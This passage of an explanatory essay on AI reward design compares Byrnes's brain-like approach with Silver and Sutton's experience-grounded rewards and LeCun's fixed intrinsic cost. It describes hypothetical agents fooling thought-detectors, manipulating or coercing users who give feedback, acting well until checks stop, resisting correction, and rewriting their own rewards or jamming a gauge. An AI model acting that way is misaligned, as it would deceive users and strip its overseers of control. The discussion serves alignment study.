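One of Byrnes's examples is fear of spiders. A behaviour-only rule could punish the sight of a large spider, but the punishment would stop when the person closed their eyes, so the person would learn to close them. People stay afraid with their eyes closed because they believe the spider is still there. Byrnes proposes that the brain's predictors generalise from seeing a spider to thinking about one, and that the steering part then produces a real penalty for the thought.

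He thinks compassion works similarly. Believing that a friend is suffering is unpleasant even if the friend is far away. People also enjoy approval, and can get some of this enjoyment just by imagining a friend's reaction. An honest person may therefore feel proud of a good deed nobody saw, or ashamed of a lie nobody discovered.

A robot with such a drive might confess to breaking the plate even in an unwatched room. Suppose the thought "my owner would be upset if she knew" reduces its reward by 1.5. Hiding the pieces where nobody can catch it then gives a reward of $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, while confessing still gives 0. The reward function now distinguishes lying from getting caught because it no longer depends on a camera.

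But it depends on detecting the thought. A commenter on the scheming essay objected that an imperfect reward based on reading thoughts would fail in the same way as one based only on behaviour. The agent could learn to follow the rules except when it can avoid or fake the internal signal. For example, the robot might come to think of hiding the pieces as tidying up, so that the thought of an upset owner never arises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, similarly argued in 2022 that training an agent against a detector of bad thoughts partly trains it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

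Byrnes agrees that many thought-reading rewards would fail, and admits that he has not shown exactly why his pessimistic argument fails for the promising ones. A partial answer from his account of the brain is that the predictors learn from what actually happens, and the planning part has no direct control over them. But he notes that people can influence their predictors indirectly, as in motivated reasoning, and that an AI able to edit its own software might rewrite its predictors.

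The neuroscience is also uncertain. Byrnes calls his account of social instincts a set of hypotheses that needs experiments and detailed maps of the brain's connections. Neuroscientists disagree about how far reinforcement learning describes the brain, as the disputes over dopamine show. Human social instincts are also only a partial success. Some people lack compassion, and many who have it still act cruelly or seize power. People have never been able to copy themselves or edit their own drives at will, so human history doesn't show how well these instincts would work in an agent that could.

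Even a good description of kindness would still have to be turned into a working reward function. One reader recommended published proposals for goals that would let people shut an AI down. Byrnes replied that such work mostly designs motives, which people can describe in words, whereas a reward function has to be runnable code that produces the motive through learning. He added that if someone could write the desired motive perfectly as code, there would be little reason to use reinforcement learning, since the agent could plan with that code directly.

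### Rewards grounded in experience

By contrast, David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement-learning researchers, argued in a 2025 essay on what they call the era of experience that agents should learn from measured consequences instead of human judgements made in advance. To help a user with fitness, for example, an agent could learn from a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and steps taken. For language lessons, the reward could come from exam results. They call such rewards grounded because the signals come from the world.

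Silver and Sutton propose rewards that depend only on behaviour and can change over time. They suggest that a neural network could select and combine the signals that make up the reward, and that user feedback could adjust the network. They also see this adjustment as a safeguard. If an agent's reward led it to make far too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change the reward before the damage became severe. They also expect the time it takes to try things in the physical world to slow such systems down. They do not claim that either safeguard guarantees safety.

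Byrnes replies that a clever way of choosing between reward functions doesn't help if every available one is dangerous. User feedback is also vulnerable because an agent can influence the user. For example, Byrnes warns that if people press a button to reward an AI for good behaviour, the AI might use force to make them press it.

Incremental correction is a reasonable way to handle mistakes that are slow, visible and reversible. An AI fitness coach that pushes its user too hard will hear complaints and can ease off. If the coach instead learned to discourage complaints, the user's feedback would look better as the coaching got worse. Byrnes has not shown that every grounded reward leads to this kind of manipulation, but Silver and Sutton's safeguard depends on honest feedback, which a scheming agent would interfere with.

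### Fixing the rule or leaving it open to correction

LeCun says that nothing outside the agent should be able to modify its intrinsic cost. Taken literally, this protects the rule from hackers and persuasive users, but also prevents its maker from repairing it. Silver and Sutton make the opposite choice. Each arrangement deals with some dangers and creates others:

| Who or what can change the rule while the agent works | What this helps with | What can still go wrong |
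|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Drift, tampering and manipulation | A mistake in the rule is permanent |
| The maker | Mistakes that the maker notices | The agent may avoid or deceive the maker |
| Users, through feedback | Mistakes that users notice | The agent may manipulate the users |
| A trained module that sets the weights | Priorities that need to vary by task | The module may switch off a guardrail |

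Today, if a trained agent does the wrong thing, developers switch it off, alter the reward and train again. This escapes the dilemma because a rule can stay fixed during each run and still improve from one to the next. Byrnes accepts that this works well now, but he expects it to fail once agents can plan well enough to treat a shutdown or repair as an obstacle, because a flawed agent could then behave well until its developers stopped checking.

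A brain-like design might allow faster corrections. The steering part could combine several drives by a weighted average, and changing the weights would immediately change the agent's long-term plans. In people, nausea similarly makes even the thought of cake unpleasant. Byrnes compares this to a car's steering wheel, which is useful only if the wheels respond right away. But when a reader objected that the agent would try to prevent most changes to its drives, Byrnes agreed that an agent with preferences about the future would generally want control over such changes.

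The agent would therefore need a motive to accept correction, and the designer would have to install it before the agent could resist. Byrnes describes a risky transition during training, in which an agent that was not competent enough to protect its goals becomes able to do so. By then, it must want people to be able to correct it. LeCun's guardrail of submission to humans might supply this motive, but if the designer got this rule wrong and made it unchangeable, nobody could rely on it to fix the agent's other rules.

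### How a correct rule can produce the wrong goal

Even if a designer wrote exactly the right rule, the agent would still choose most of its plans using its value function, which it learns from limited experience. Byrnes uses "outer alignment" to mean that the reward function matches the designer's intentions, and "inner alignment" to mean that the value function matches the reward function. A failure of inner alignment is called goal misgeneralization.

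This can happen with LeCun's critic. Suppose a green light comes on whenever the robot charges at its dock. A critic that has learned "charging leads to low cost" and one that has learned "green lights lead to low cost" would make identical predictions throughout training, both with zero squared error. In a new house with a green lamp, the second critic would send the robot to the lamp. The robot's battery would stay low, the intrinsic cost would rise, and the critic would eventually correct itself.

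That correction comes only after the robot has acted on the mistake. A wasted trip to a lamp does no lasting harm, but if the critic wrongly favours a plan to escape or to rewrite the intrinsic cost, the agent may carry out the plan before it is corrected. More training on ordinary days would not necessarily help, since nothing like such a plan occurs on them.

Byrnes describes other ways the learned goal can go wrong. An agent can give credit to the wrong cause, as when someone punched by one twin becomes nervous around the other. Its concepts can also change. An AI may learn to do "what my owner wants" while assuming that its owner's wishes are consistent. When it discovers that people want contradictory things, it is unclear what the old goal requires.

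People sometimes depart from their innate rewards in ways that most of us would approve of. Many avoid ever trying addictive drugs, although the drugs would be rewarding, because their value function rates addiction as bad. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their own rewards to match what they value. If someone had designed those rewards, they would see this as an agent escaping its specification.

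Byrnes concludes that designers should not want the value function to match the rule perfectly. If the rule bases reward on a battery gauge, a value function that predicted reward perfectly would assign a very high value to jamming the gauge. Designers need the agent to learn from the rule that charging is good without learning that a jammed gauge is just as good, even though the rule rewards both equally.
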